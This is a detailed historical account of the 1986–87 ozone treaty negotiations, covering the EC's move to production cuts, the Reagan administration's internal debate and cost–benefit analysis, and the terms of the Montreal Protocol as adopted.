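In April, officials at several American agencies wanted to accept the EC's 20 per cent cut and stop pressing for more. In *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Assistant Secretary of State John Negroponte asked a senior colleague to telephone those agencies and win the delegation some flexibility. The delegates went to Geneva with permission to explore deeper cuts, but not to agree to any.

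### From a cap on factories to a cut in output

The EC changed its position the most. A British minister told Parliament that in November 1986 EC ministers had authorised the Commission to negotiate on the basis that existing EC measures were "intrinsically sound" but might need some changes (Hansard, 1987). Those measures included the cap on production capacity that the EC had proposed worldwide in 1985.

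On 2 December the EC gave delegates a discussion paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), which went beyond the cap by suggesting a limit on existing producers' actual output, possibly at the 1986 level, as an interim first stage. The paper proposed no cut and stated that its ideas were not a formal EC position.

In February the Commission's delegate supported an early production freeze and said "some reduction" could be a desirable precaution if industry had time to adjust. Environment ministers agreed on 19 and 20 March to seek a freeze, then a cut by a specified percentage, then regular reviews. The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), written five days before the April session, put the EC's opening offer at a 20 per cent cut within six years of the protocol's entry into force. The cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds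 of the parties voted to change it. By early May, Benedick was describing the EC's offer as a 20 per cent cut after four years.

The change was large on paper. The capacity cap allowed EC output to grow by about half. A freeze would hold it near 310 kilotonnes a year, and a 20 per cent cut would lower it to about 250.

The cut was still easier for the EC than the one it had refused in 1985. The Toronto Group's first option would have cut the EC's use of CFCs in sprays by about 80 kilotonnes a year. A 20 per cent cut in production came to about 60 kilotonnes, and the EC could choose which uses to reduce. If exports and other uses stayed level, it could meet the target by roughly halving its use of CFCs in sprays.

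### What moved the EC

The EC itself gave only one reason. Its delegate said in February that the first full review of the controls would take so long that it made sense to reduce production in the meantime. Politics inside and outside the EC probably mattered too, though the evidence is stronger for some influences than for others.

On 1 January 1987 Belgium replaced Britain, one of the two most reluctant governments, as chair of the EC's Council and began to speak for the members. But the chair could not commit the other members to a cut. Britain took part in the March decision and could have resisted it, so the change of chair explains the EC's tone better than it explains why Britain consented.

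West Germany went further than the EC's common position. Its delegate said in April that German law would allow a partial or even total ban on CFC use. Other EC producers would have lost customers under a German ban, which gave their governments a reason to settle on a common rule. UNEP's reports cover only the international sessions, so how hard Germany pressed this in private can only be inferred.

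In April, Tolba took charge of the hardest bargaining and gathered a small group of delegation heads. Negroponte (1987) listed its members for his superiors in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*. They came from the United States, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union and Japan, with Britain, Belgium, Denmark and the Commission attending for the EC. Those three countries were the previous, current and next holders of the Council chair, so the rotation included Denmark and left out France, which along with Britain was the most reluctant government. The group met only after EC ministers had accepted a cut in principle, so it may explain why the EC brought its date for the cut forward by two years, but not why the EC accepted a cut at all.

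Trade measures are the other likely influence. The United States wanted the protocol to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and its delegate said in April that countries should not profit from refusing a share of the responsibility. The threat was credible because a legal expert from GATT, then the world trade agreement, advised that such restrictions could be lawful as a way to protect health. The EC exported large amounts of CFCs, so it had a lot to lose by staying out. In model articles submitted in December, the European Community (1987) proposed only to study import restrictions. By February it supported a total ban on imports from non-parties.

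That reversal is consistent with fear of exclusion, but it also suited European producers, since a ban would keep outside competitors from selling in the EC. None of the EC's papers mentions American trade measures as a reason for the change. Negroponte's April memo warned that Congress and the courts might impose controls in the United States alone, but his stated worry was the harm to American companies.

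### Production or consumption

Canada's plan for dividing a global limit among countries made little progress. It based each country's share 75 per cent on national income and 25 per cent on population. A delegate from a developing country objected that this favoured the rich. In a letter that UNEP (1987) circulated, the United States rejected "Rights to Pollute" and doubted that countries could agree on a formula. The State Department said more bluntly in its position paper that such allocations would seriously disadvantage the United States.

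Negotiators then had to decide what each country should limit. The EC wanted to limit production. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries preferred a measure closer to what each country used, which the Americans called "adjusted production" and the treaty later called consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The American version also subtracted any CFCs that a country destroyed.

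The choice affected who could sell CFCs to whom. Suppose country A makes 300 tonnes, uses 200 and sells 100 to country C, which makes none. Country B makes 300 tonnes and uses them all. The table shows what happens if the treaty freezes each country at its current level.

| Country | Freeze on production | Freeze on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| A, the exporter | Keeps C as a customer | Can lose C to a competitor |
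| B, which supplies itself | Can sell to C only by taking CFCs from its own users | Can make 100 tonnes more and sell them to C |
| C, the importer | Depends on A and cannot build a factory | Can buy from anyone, or make its own 100 tonnes |
| World total | 600 tonnes | 600 tonnes |

The same 600 tonnes reach the atmosphere either way. The EC was in A's position. One delegate warned that a production freeze would give existing producers a monopoly.

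The difference grows when limits tighten. If production is cut by 20 per cent, A makes 240 tonnes and can keep 200 for its own users, leaving C 40 instead of 100. If consumption is cut by 20 per cent, C still has the right to 80. In February, a delegate warned that small countries might face shortages if producers served their home markets first.

The EC also had good practical arguments for limiting production. Production was easier to police than use, because a few companies made CFCs while millions of people and firms used them. In April the Commission's delegate added that limiting supply would raise prices and push every kind of user towards substitutes, without officials having to decide which uses mattered most.

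The Americans answered that their method needed only four figures a year from each country, and that most countries could easily obtain them. Their case for crediting destroyed CFCs was weaker, because nobody yet destroyed CFCs on a large scale. CFCs inside traded goods, such as refrigerators, also complicated any count based on use.

Sweden and the EC provided the basis for a compromise in April. Countries would first freeze production and imports separately, then limit both production and consumption when the cuts began. This would keep the EC's control on production while making each country responsible for its own consumption. Most delegates liked the idea but had to consult their governments before accepting it.

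### Arguing from uncertainty

Watson had advised governments to leave the Antarctic hole out of their decisions until scientists understood it, but UNEP's deputy head mentioned the hole in his opening speech in December. In February, Argentina's delegate pointed out that the ozone loss reached almost to his country's southern border.

West Germany made the clearest case for acting before proof. In April, its delegate conceded that nobody had yet scientifically established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to human health. But he argued that the processes were so slow that proof would probably come too late for effective countermeasures. He thought scientists had enough evidence that CFCs were affecting the ozone layer to justify severe restrictions worldwide.

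The American delegate had used a simpler comparison in February, saying that engineers build safeguards into a bridge without first proving that it would collapse. He also warned against relying on methane to offset the loss of ozone. Methane stays in the air for much less time than CFCs, so its protection would fade sooner if emissions fell.

Japan and the Soviet Union drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Japan's delegate cited the cost of controls, the lack of substitutes and doubts about how ozone was depleted, and said many countries could not support strict measures. The Soviet delegate wanted a scientifically based list of chemicals before any freeze, and wanted to start with controls that most countries could accept, even if they were modest. The Soviet Union also opposed 1986 as the base year and wanted to use years after the protocol took effect instead. A later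 base year could let a country raise its output before the limits applied.

The German argument is strong on timing, because CFCs last so long, but it doesn't establish how large the first cut should be. The argument for modest cuts is that a strict treaty that major producers refuse to join may protect less ozone than a weaker one they accept. The EC used this argument to justify stopping at 20 per cent. But the EC and Japan were among the producers whose participation was in question, so they were partly citing their own reluctance as a reason for a weaker treaty.

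### The Chairman's text of 30 April 1987

Lang had drafted a control article in February with a first cut of 10 to 50 per cent. He had to leave the April session on its second day, and Tolba issued a new draft after talks with his small group. American officials called this draft the Chairman's text.

Tolba had opened the session by proposing a freeze in 1990, then cuts of 20 per cent every two years until production reached zero in 2000. The table below shows the stages in the much weaker draft he issued on 30 April. The third column is based on the protocol taking effect in 1988, as he hoped.

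| Stage | Years after entry into force | Date | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 2 | 1990 | 100% |
| First cut, of 20% | 4 | 1992 | 80% |
| Further cut of 30%, alternative (a): only if a majority of parties votes for it | 6 | 1994 | 50% |
| Further cut of 30%, alternative (b): unless two-thirds of parties vote against it | 8 | 1996 | 50% |

Under alternative (a), parties had to decide on the further cut within two years of entry into force, and under (b) within four. Industry would therefore have four years' notice in either case.

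The voting rules mattered more than the dates. With 30 parties voting, the cut under alternative (a) would go ahead only if at least 16 voted for it. Under (b), it would go ahead unless at least 20 voted against it, so 11 supporters were enough to keep it. The EC and Japan preferred (a). Canada, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand preferred (b), and Benedick thought the Soviet Union was leaning that way.

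Square brackets marked the parts of the text still in dispute, including the 30 per cent figure, the number of years for each stage, and the choice between adjusted production and production plus imports. A freeze and cuts would apply to CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, while CFC-114 and CFC-115 were listed in brackets. The scientists at Würzburg had warned that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not be enough, but the EC's delegate said its proposals still covered only those two.

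The Chairman's text did not cover halons. UNEP's governing body had asked for a protocol on CFCs, and delegates had argued since December over whether it could cover other chemicals. Tolba agreed to seek a wider mandate. The United States wanted halons in the treaty but would accept only a freeze on them, because its armed forces used them.

The draft also let parties vote on adding or removing chemicals and on further cuts, with "eventual elimination" as a bracketed objective. The parties would review the controls in 1990 and every four years after that, and a scientific panel would meet at least a year before each review.

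No delegation formally accepted the text. Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. Negroponte nevertheless reported general agreement that the final protocol would probably look much like the Chairman's text. Tolba asked governments to comment by 19 June, and Benedick promised only that the United States would study the details.

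## May–June 1987: hats and sunscreen, cost–benefit analysis and the decision in Washington

When Benedick came back from Geneva, American officials no longer agreed on what they wanted from a protocol. Since November 1986 the delegation had worked from instructions to seek a freeze and then cuts of up to 95 per cent. Allen Wallis, an under secretary, had approved the instructions on behalf of Secretary of State George Shultz, but other agencies had agreed to them only at staff level. In May 1987 several cabinet departments asked the Domestic Policy Council, chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, to review the position before talks resumed on 29 June.

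Doubts had been building since the winter. In February Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow working for the Council, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified phasing down CFCs. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified American records, the main opposition came from the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office and the White House science office. The sceptics had a fair procedural complaint, since neither President Reagan nor his cabinet had approved a policy that would require new domestic regulations. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality objected on 20 May that it was "quite late for a reversal".

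### A court deadline and a Senate vote

The sceptics could not leave things as they were, because American law required EPA to make a decision. Under a 1977 addition to the Clean Air Act, the head of EPA had to propose controls on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers public health or welfare. A credible forecast could meet that test, so Congress had already decided that the US government should not wait for proof of ozone loss.

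David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) described the group's lawsuit against EPA in *Saving the Ozone Layer*, an episode of the history podcast BackStory. In its last days, the Carter administration had issued a finding that refrigerants, solvents and foams also threatened the ozone layer, which obliged EPA to restrict them. NRDC waited to sue until William Ruckelshaus took over EPA in 1983, because it feared that Reagan's first EPA chief would revoke the finding. NRDC agreed to settle after EPA's John Hoffman called Doniger to ask for two years to build up the evidence, warning that a quick victory in court would produce "the wrong answer".

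The settlement gave EPA until 1 May 1987 to propose a decision and until 1 November to make it final. In early May EPA and NRDC jointly asked the court to move those dates to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988. In draft Senate testimony, now in the Reagan Library, EPA head Lee Thomas explained that publishing an American proposal during the talks might disrupt them. If governments failed to agree in Montreal in September, EPA would have to propose its decision less than three months later.

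Congress was also pressing for action. Benedick (1987) told his superiors in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that the Senate had passed a resolution 80–2 on 5 June calling for a treaty that would promptly and automatically cut the chemicals by at least 50 per cent and later virtually eliminate them. Bills in both houses would have cut American use by up to 95 per cent whatever other countries did. The resolution did not bind Reagan, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty.

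### What Hodel proposed

At the Domestic Policy Council's meeting on 20 May, which Thomas also attended, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel suggested that the government could urge people to protect themselves from the sun, as a possible alternative to restricting CFCs. His exact words are uncertain. Doniger recalled that an informant at EPA told him about the remark and that he passed it to the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters got the Interior Department to confirm it. He recalled this happening straight after the meeting, but the story did not appear until 29 May.

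The next day, the Los Angeles Times reported Hodel's side in *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. His spokesman, David Prosperi, did not deny the suggestion, but said that Hodel had "no particular affinity" for a public awareness campaign and only wanted Reagan to have several options. An aide who would not be named defended the idea more strongly, asking why the President should be "boxed into" regulation that conflicted with his philosophy. TIME reported in *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* that Hodel had recommended against signing the treaty at all, then backed off and called his plan one of several options.

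His department's later position supports the milder version, at least for June. In the Domestic Policy Council's memo to Reagan that month, Interior backed a treaty with a freeze and opposed only an automatic timetable for further cuts. The memo's numbered options did not include a sun-protection campaign. The idea had not come from Hodel alone. In its fact sheet for the May meeting, the budget office had pointed out that changes in people's behaviour had raised skin cancer rates and could therefore lower them.

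Campaigners immediately ridiculed the proposal as the "Ray-Ban Plan", and a spokesman for the company that made the sunglasses offered to set Hodel up as a distributor. Several environmental groups called for his resignation, and a White House official told reporters that the plan was "not a serious option". A Herblock cartoon, reproduced in *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*, from Voices & Visions, added further advice: "in case of nuclear war, just dig a hole". A letter from Hodel went into the Congressional Record on the day the Senate voted on the resolution, which only two senators opposed.

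### Protection instead of prevention

People joked about hats and sunscreen without rebutting the argument for them, which resembles the case for adapting to AI instead of limiting it. Time in the sun was the main known risk factor for the common skin cancers. The budget office's paper, in the Reagan Library, estimated that the world would lose 2 per cent of its ozone by about 2010 if CFC emissions grew by 1 per cent a year. That loss would raise the rates of the two common skin cancers among men in San Francisco by 2 to 12 per cent. A man could probably offset the extra exposure by spending a tenth less time in strong sun. He could start at once and without the agreement of Japan or the Soviet Union, while a cut in CFCs would take decades to have its full effect.

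However, hats and sunscreen would not protect crops or the fish and wildlife that Hodel's own department was responsible for protecting, and they would do nothing about the warming that CFCs cause. In experiments that simulated ozone losses of 16 to 25 per cent, three-quarters of the soybean varieties tested gave lower yields, in some cases by a quarter, though models predicted much smaller ozone losses for the next few decades. Ultraviolet light also damaged the larvae of fish, shrimp and crabs, and the plants at the base of the aquatic food web. These harms to crops and aquatic life were poorly understood.

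The Council of Economic Advisers, the President's economists, pointed out in its notes for the 20 May meeting that staying out of the sun also has a cost. People value being able to go outdoors freely, so the cost includes what they would pay to avoid changing their habits. The advisers put the total cost to the United States of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at no more than $13 billion. Divided among about 240 million Americans, that is roughly $54 each, paid once. Extra precautions would have been cheaper only if a lifetime of them, including the lost enjoyment, cost the average person less than that.

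Doniger gave the reporters a rougher estimate, that a hat, two bottles of sunscreen and a pair of sunglasses for every American would cost $10 billion a year. That is about $41 a person, which is believable. His figure overstated the extra cost, because many people already bought these things and people with dark skin needed them much less. But even a tenth of it would have matched, in a single year, the roughly $1 billion that industry expected CFC controls to cost over a decade or so.

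It was also unlikely that enough people would follow the advice. Doctors already warned against too much sun, yet the country had more than 400,000 cases of the common skin cancers a year. That same week, the Michigan Daily quoted a complaint that people were not taking the trouble or time to protect themselves (*Cancer society to offer free screening*, 1987). Childhood exposure affects a person's lifelong risk, so the campaign would also have had to persuade parents and schools.

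The plan would also have moved the burden from those who made and used CFCs to those exposed to the extra ultraviolet light. Farm workers could not easily stay indoors. People in countries that had used few CFCs, and people not yet born, would have had to protect themselves from the effects of others' emissions. If the campaign failed, a later government could not recover the CFCs released in the meantime. The advice itself was sound, and Doniger agreed that people should wear hats in strong sun. CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone under any treaty, so sun protection made sense alongside controls but was a poor substitute for them.

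### The economists' calculation

The analysis that most weakened the sceptics' case came from economists who usually shared their outlook. The Council of Economic Advisers admitted in its notes for a later meeting with Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), that it had at first doubted the wisdom of regulation because environmentalists had too often "cried 'wolf'". On 15 May one of its members, Thomas Moore, sent the White House a comparison of costs and benefits that used EPA's estimates of skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive and those born by 2075.

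| Step | American deaths avoided | Value of avoiding them | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | about $1.3 trillion | at most $13 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | not estimated |

The advisers put the benefits of the first step at about 100 times the cost, which implies the $1.3 trillion in the table. The figures for the further cut valued each death at about $1.35 million ($106 billion divided by 78,700 deaths). At that value, 992,900 deaths come to $1.34 trillion. The fact sheet for the cabinet used the vaguer phrase "hundreds of billions". Even at $300 billion, the benefits would have been 23 times the cost.

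The costs were low because firms were wasting CFCs. EPA's consultants had catalogued more than 600 ways to use less of them. Garages could test car air conditioners for leaks with another gas, service engineers could recycle the CFC-11 in large chillers instead of venting it, and food companies could switch from foam packaging to paper. EPA thought such measures could cut American use by 30 per cent for less than 15 cents a kilogram. At the 1985 level of use, the cost would be about $10 million a year.

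EPA's draft testimony put the total cost of a 30 per cent cut at about $700 million up to 2000, while the advisers attributed an estimate of $3–4 billion to EPA. The higher estimate may combine two sources, since EPA expected the cut to cost 3.5 times as much as a freeze and industry estimated that a freeze would cost $1 billion. Moore used the higher estimate to calculate the $13 billion ceiling, so if that estimate was too high, the error made regulation look worse.

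These numbers show how likely the forecast had to be for the first step to pay. Suppose that the forecast is either right, with probability *p*, or so wrong that controls save nobody. The first step is worth taking if:

*p* × $1,300 billion > $13 billion

The break-even probability is therefore 1 per cent. For the further cut, it is the cost divided by $106 billion. If that cut also cost $13 billion, it would break even if the forecast had a 12 per cent chance of being right. At any cost above $53 billion, that chance would have to be more than 50 per cent.

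The advisers compared controls with no controls at all, but the dispute was largely about whether to commit now or after more research. Their 1 per cent figure is strong evidence against never regulating but weaker evidence against waiting five years, so a sceptic could accept it and still want to wait. At Leesburg, Hammitt had compared acting early with acting later and found a break-even chance of 30 to 50 per cent, which is much harder to meet.

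### How much the answer depended on the assumptions

The calculation included deaths as late as 2165, 178 years ahead. According to the June memo to Reagan, some scientists thought such long projections took too little account of future changes in medicine, technology and habits. The way the economists valued distant deaths mattered even more. Their average of $1.35 million a death was already discounted, meaning that they had reduced the value of future benefits. Many of the deaths were about a century away, so the average could be that high only if the economists discounted lightly or expected people to value life more as incomes rose.

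Stephen DeCanio, who had been a senior economist on the Council's staff, later defended this choice in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003). He argued that once officials gave future generations the same weight as their own, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Giving future generations less weight weakens the case for regulation. The next table assumes that the average avoided death lies 100 years ahead, and applies a further yearly discount to the benefits but not to the costs.

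| Further discount per year | Benefit per dollar of cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 1% |
| 1% | $37 | 3% |
| 2% | $14 | 7% |
| 3% | $5 | 19% |
| 4% | $2 | about 50% |
| 5% | $0.76 | none: costs exceed benefits |

By comparison, errors in the chemistry mattered little. If the forecast of deaths was double the true number, the return fell only from $100 to $50.

The advisers also said that they assumed no change in behaviour and no breakthrough in treating cancer. If better medicine prevented 80 per cent of the deaths, people's precautions halved the rest, and the forecast had only an even chance of being right, the return would be 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $5 for each dollar. With a further discount of 2 per cent a year, it would be about 70 cents. A critic could therefore make the first step appear to cost more than it returned, but only by combining several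 unfavourable assumptions with a low weight on future lives.

Growth in CFC use was another large assumption. In its testimony, EPA assumed that without controls CFC use would rise by 2.5 per cent a year, to about five times its starting level by 2050. On that basis it expected 2 million extra American deaths, of which a worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million and a worldwide halving 1.9 million. The further cut seemed to add so little because most of the predicted deaths came from growth that a freeze would already have stopped. EPA's totals were nearly twice the advisers', perhaps because it assumed limits in every country, while the draft protocol allowed developing countries to increase their use.

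The benefits to Americans also depended on cuts worldwide, while the $13 billion covered only cuts at home. The United States used about 27 per cent of the world's CFCs. If acting alone had brought roughly a quarter of the benefit, the return would still have been about $25 for each dollar, though it would have shrunk as other countries' use grew. The administration's main objection to acting alone was that American companies would lose business to foreign ones.

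Other omissions made the estimate too low. It left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts, damage to crops, and everyone outside the United States. EPA's risk assessment also left out the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody had established its cause, so the American cost–benefit case was based on the forecast of global loss. Thomas still planned to tell senators that early evidence that chlorine played a role in the hole made action more urgent.

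### From the cabinet to the President

The meeting of 20 May ended without agreement. In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (1987), Negroponte urged Shultz to write to Meese because some agencies were causing delay. Benedick helped draft the letter on 29 May, the day the hats story broke, and Shultz sent it on 1 June.

In his letter, which the State Department released, Shultz warned that a reversal would damage the United States' credibility abroad and could lead to controls that applied only to American companies. He thought industry could make the 20 per cent cut with existing products and methods, and would have 8 to 12 years to develop the substitutes needed for the further 30 per cent. He proposed to continue under the existing instructions or, if others objected, to take the dispute to Reagan at once. Meese replied the next day that the cabinet council should finish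 its review first, according to the Office of the Attorney General (1987).

By the time the council met again on 11 June, most agencies accepted a freeze and a 20 per cent cut. They still disagreed about a further 30 per cent cut, especially about whether it should happen automatically. Thomas wanted a firm schedule because it would give companies a reason to invest in substitutes. A panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists convened by EPA had concluded that substitutes were slow to appear mainly because they had no market. A company that built a factory for a substitute would lose its money if governments later failed to vote for the cut.

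Reagan discussed the options with the council on 18 June. He saw the memo on 24 June and initialled it to show what he chose.

| Question | Reagan's choice | Supporters | Other options and their supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should the treaty take effect? | When a substantial share of producing and consuming countries have joined, in the US delegation's judgement | State, EPA, Defense, Energy, Health | A fixed formula based on producing countries: Interior, Commerce, Justice, environmental council, science office |
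| Should the United States seek credit for its 1978 spray-can ban? | No | State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, trade office | Yes: Interior, environmental council, science office |
| How should the 20% cut happen? | Automatically, unless two-thirds of parties vote against it | State, EPA, Justice, environmental council, Health, Energy, trade office; Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | By majority vote: Interior. No scheduled cut: science office |
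| How should the further 30% cut happen? | Automatically, unless two-thirds of parties vote against it | State, EPA | By majority vote: Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, environmental council, trade office. No scheduled cut: Commerce, Interior, science office |
| Should the treaty restrict trade with countries outside it? | Yes | State, EPA, Justice, Interior, science office, Energy, trade office, Health | Only as a last resort: Commerce |

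Reagan also approved five proposals that the whole council supported. These included a freeze on CFCs and halons, a grace period until 2000 for developing countries, and extra voting weight for the main producers and consumers. The council's members still disagreed about how reliable the science was, but they recommended action because CFCs last so long in the air.

The further 30 per cent cut was Reagan's boldest choice, because nine agencies had opposed making it automatic and only two had supported it. Interior had also backed the freeze and the trade restrictions that Reagan approved, so the National Security Archive is wrong to describe him as rejecting every option Interior supported. State and EPA also got less than they had wanted in 1986, when the American goal was cuts of up to 95 per cent. Reagan's timetable stopped at 50 per cent, and any further cuts depended on later scientific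 reviews.

The sceptics also won a condition. In his formal instructions of 25 June, Reagan told the delegation to ensure that the treaty took effect only once "well above a majority" of the major producing and consuming countries had ratified it (White House, 1987). This protected American companies against rivals in countries that stayed out, but also gave those countries some power to delay the treaty.

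### Why Reagan chose as he did

On the day of the meeting, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within six days he had sided with the State Department on every disputed point. Participants and later researchers give different explanations for his decision.

Benedick gave Shultz most of the credit for the decision. Shultz's deputy, John Whitehead, sent the White House a short defence of each State Department position on the evening of 18 June. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein credited cost–benefit thinking, an argument that Physics Today summarised in *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives in June 1987.

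Others point to Reagan himself. Surgeons had removed a skin cancer from his nose in the summer of 1985, and he loved riding on his ranch. Shultz later suggested that these experiences helped Reagan see what was at stake, according to *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed* (Waxman, 2019). Thomas told Waxman that Reagan became more supportive once it was clear that business backed the policy and that substitutes would have a market. Doniger said he did not know whether the skin cancer had mattered.

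Doniger also recalled Meese arguing for a treaty on the grounds that, without one, NRDC would win its lawsuit and American companies would face stricter rules than their competitors. The Archive, however, suspects that Meese sided with Hodel. According to the options memo, his department stood between the two camps. It favoured an automatic 20 per cent cut but wanted a vote before the next one.

Most of these accounts better explain why Reagan wanted a treaty than why he approved an automatic second cut. Industry had endorsed only a freeze. The lawsuit gave him a reason to want common rules, but did not determine how strict they should be. The economists thought the further cut was probably justified, but they stressed that it would follow another scientific review, and their figures gave no reason to prefer an automatic cut to one that needed a vote. Shultz and Thomas had asked for the automatic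 cut, and 80 senators had voted for a treaty that went further. Their pressure is the best explanation for Reagan's choice, and the economists' work made that choice easier to defend for a president who disliked regulation.

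## September 1987: what the Montreal Protocol required and how it handled uncertainty

Reagan's instructions settled the American position, but many of the treaty's numbers were still undecided. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which legal experts prepared in The Hague in July, had square brackets even in its title, because governments had not agreed whether the treaty should cover anything besides CFCs. Delegates negotiated in Montreal for nine days, ending with a formal conference from 14 to 16 September. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), 55 states and the EC took part. The observers included India, Greenpeace, DuPont's Canadian company and the US Air Force.

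The Official Journal of the European Communities published the final text as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988). The table compares the adopted text with the July draft.

| Issue | July draft | Treaty of 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Halons | A freeze in brackets, or only a resolution | Freeze |
| Halving of CFCs | 8 or 10 years after entry into force | July 1998 |
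| Vote needed to stop the halving | Two-thirds of parties, with half of world consumption | Two-thirds of parties, with two-thirds of the parties' consumption |
| Developing countries that may delay | Those using under 0.1 or 0.2 kg a person, for 5 or 10 years | Those using under 0.3 kg a person, for 10 years |
| Entry into force | 9 ratifications, perhaps with 60% of world production | 11 ratifications, with two-thirds of world consumption |

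The compromise on limiting both production and consumption nearly failed in Washington. Robert Reinstein, the American trade official who negotiated the control article, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that he and an EC official had worked out the idea over dinner. Neither had permission to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so. The EPA still objected when the Montreal session began, and Reinstein pushed the compromise through that week.

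Twenty-four states and the EC signed the protocol on 16 September. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a U.S. Department of State cable to American embassies, lists the signatories, including the United States, Canada, Japan, eight of the EC's twelve members, and eight developing countries, among them Egypt, Kenya and Mexico. The Soviet delegates expected their government to sign but wanted Moscow to study the text first. China, Brazil and South Korea attended but did not sign.

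The final wording was also firmer about the science than the July preamble, which had recognised "the possibility" that CFC emissions could significantly deplete ozone. The conference dropped the words "the possibility", although nobody had yet proved what caused the Antarctic hole. It also made eliminating the chemicals the ultimate objective, to be pursued "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge".

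### The freeze and the cuts

Article 2 sets the limits, all measured against 1986 levels. The freeze dates are counted from 1 January 1989, when the treaty took effect.

| From | Chemicals | Limit on consumption | Limit on production, with the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | Five CFCs | 100% | 110% |
| 1 January 1992 | Three halons | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | Five CFCs | 80% | 90% |
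| 1 July 1998 | Five CFCs | 50% | 65% |

Producers could use the extra allowance only to supply developing countries' basic needs, or to take over output from another country's plants.

The long gap before the halving gave companies time to develop substitutes. It also left time for several scientific reviews, after which the parties could cancel the halving. Cancelling it would require two-thirds of those voting, and those countries would have to account for two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, estimated that the United States and the EC each used about 30 per cent of the world's total. If the parties together used 80 per cent, the United States and the EC would each account for 37.5 per cent of the parties' consumption, enough for either to block cancellation alone.

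Slow ratification would delay the freeze but not the cuts, which had calendar dates. A country that joined late had to meet all the limits then in force, so governments could not gain extra time by waiting to join.

The treaty required a freeze on halons but no cuts. Reinstein recalled that the Americans and Soviets both wanted to keep them for military use, particularly in aircraft. The science on halons was also less settled. The July draft marked their ozone-depleting potentials as provisional, and the treaty left the details of applying the freeze until after the first scientific review.

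### Adding up different chemicals

The limits apply to a group of chemicals together. Under Article 3, a country multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ODP and adds the results. Suppose a country used 60 tonnes of CFC-11, mostly in foam, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, mostly to clean electronics. The table shows some ways it could comply.

| | CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) | CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) | Weighted total |
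|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 use | 60 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| 1993 limit, sparing electronics | 40 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| 1993 limit, sparing foam | 60 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 1998 limit, sparing electronics | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 10 + 40 = 50 |

Halons form a separate group. If this country also used 2 tonnes of halon-1301, which has an ODP of 10, they would count as 20 weighted tonnes. If halons and CFCs shared one limit, the country could give up those 2 tonnes and use 20 more tonnes of CFC-11. Separate limits prevented such swaps, and they were sensible while the halon figures were so uncertain.

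Weighting also removed the old dispute over spray cans, since the treaty limits CFCs regardless of their use. The result favoured Europe at first. McDonald (1989) pointed out in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* that other countries could make the early cuts by restricting aerosols, which the United States had already done.

A footnote describes the ODP values as estimates that scientists would review, and parties could change them by vote. Halon-2402 had no value until the parties agreed on 6.0 in May 1989. Six months later, UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the first reviews under the treaty. It put CFC-114 at 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 1.0 in the treaty, and halon-1301 at 7.8 to 13.2. The values for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which made up most of the tonnage, barely changed.

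### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Each party had to limit both its production and its consumption (production plus imports minus exports). Chemicals destroyed by approved methods did not count as production, which gave the Americans the credit they had wanted. CFCs already inside a refrigerator or other product did not count either, so customs officers didn't have to measure the contents of every traded appliance.

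These limits would achieve little if factories moved to countries that stayed out. Article 4 therefore restricted trade with them in stages:

1. By 1 January 1990, parties would ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-parties.
2. By 1992, they would draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list would ban those imports within a year of its taking effect.
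3. By 1994, they would decide whether it was feasible to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would now have a recorded consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80. Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies for equipment to make CFCs there.

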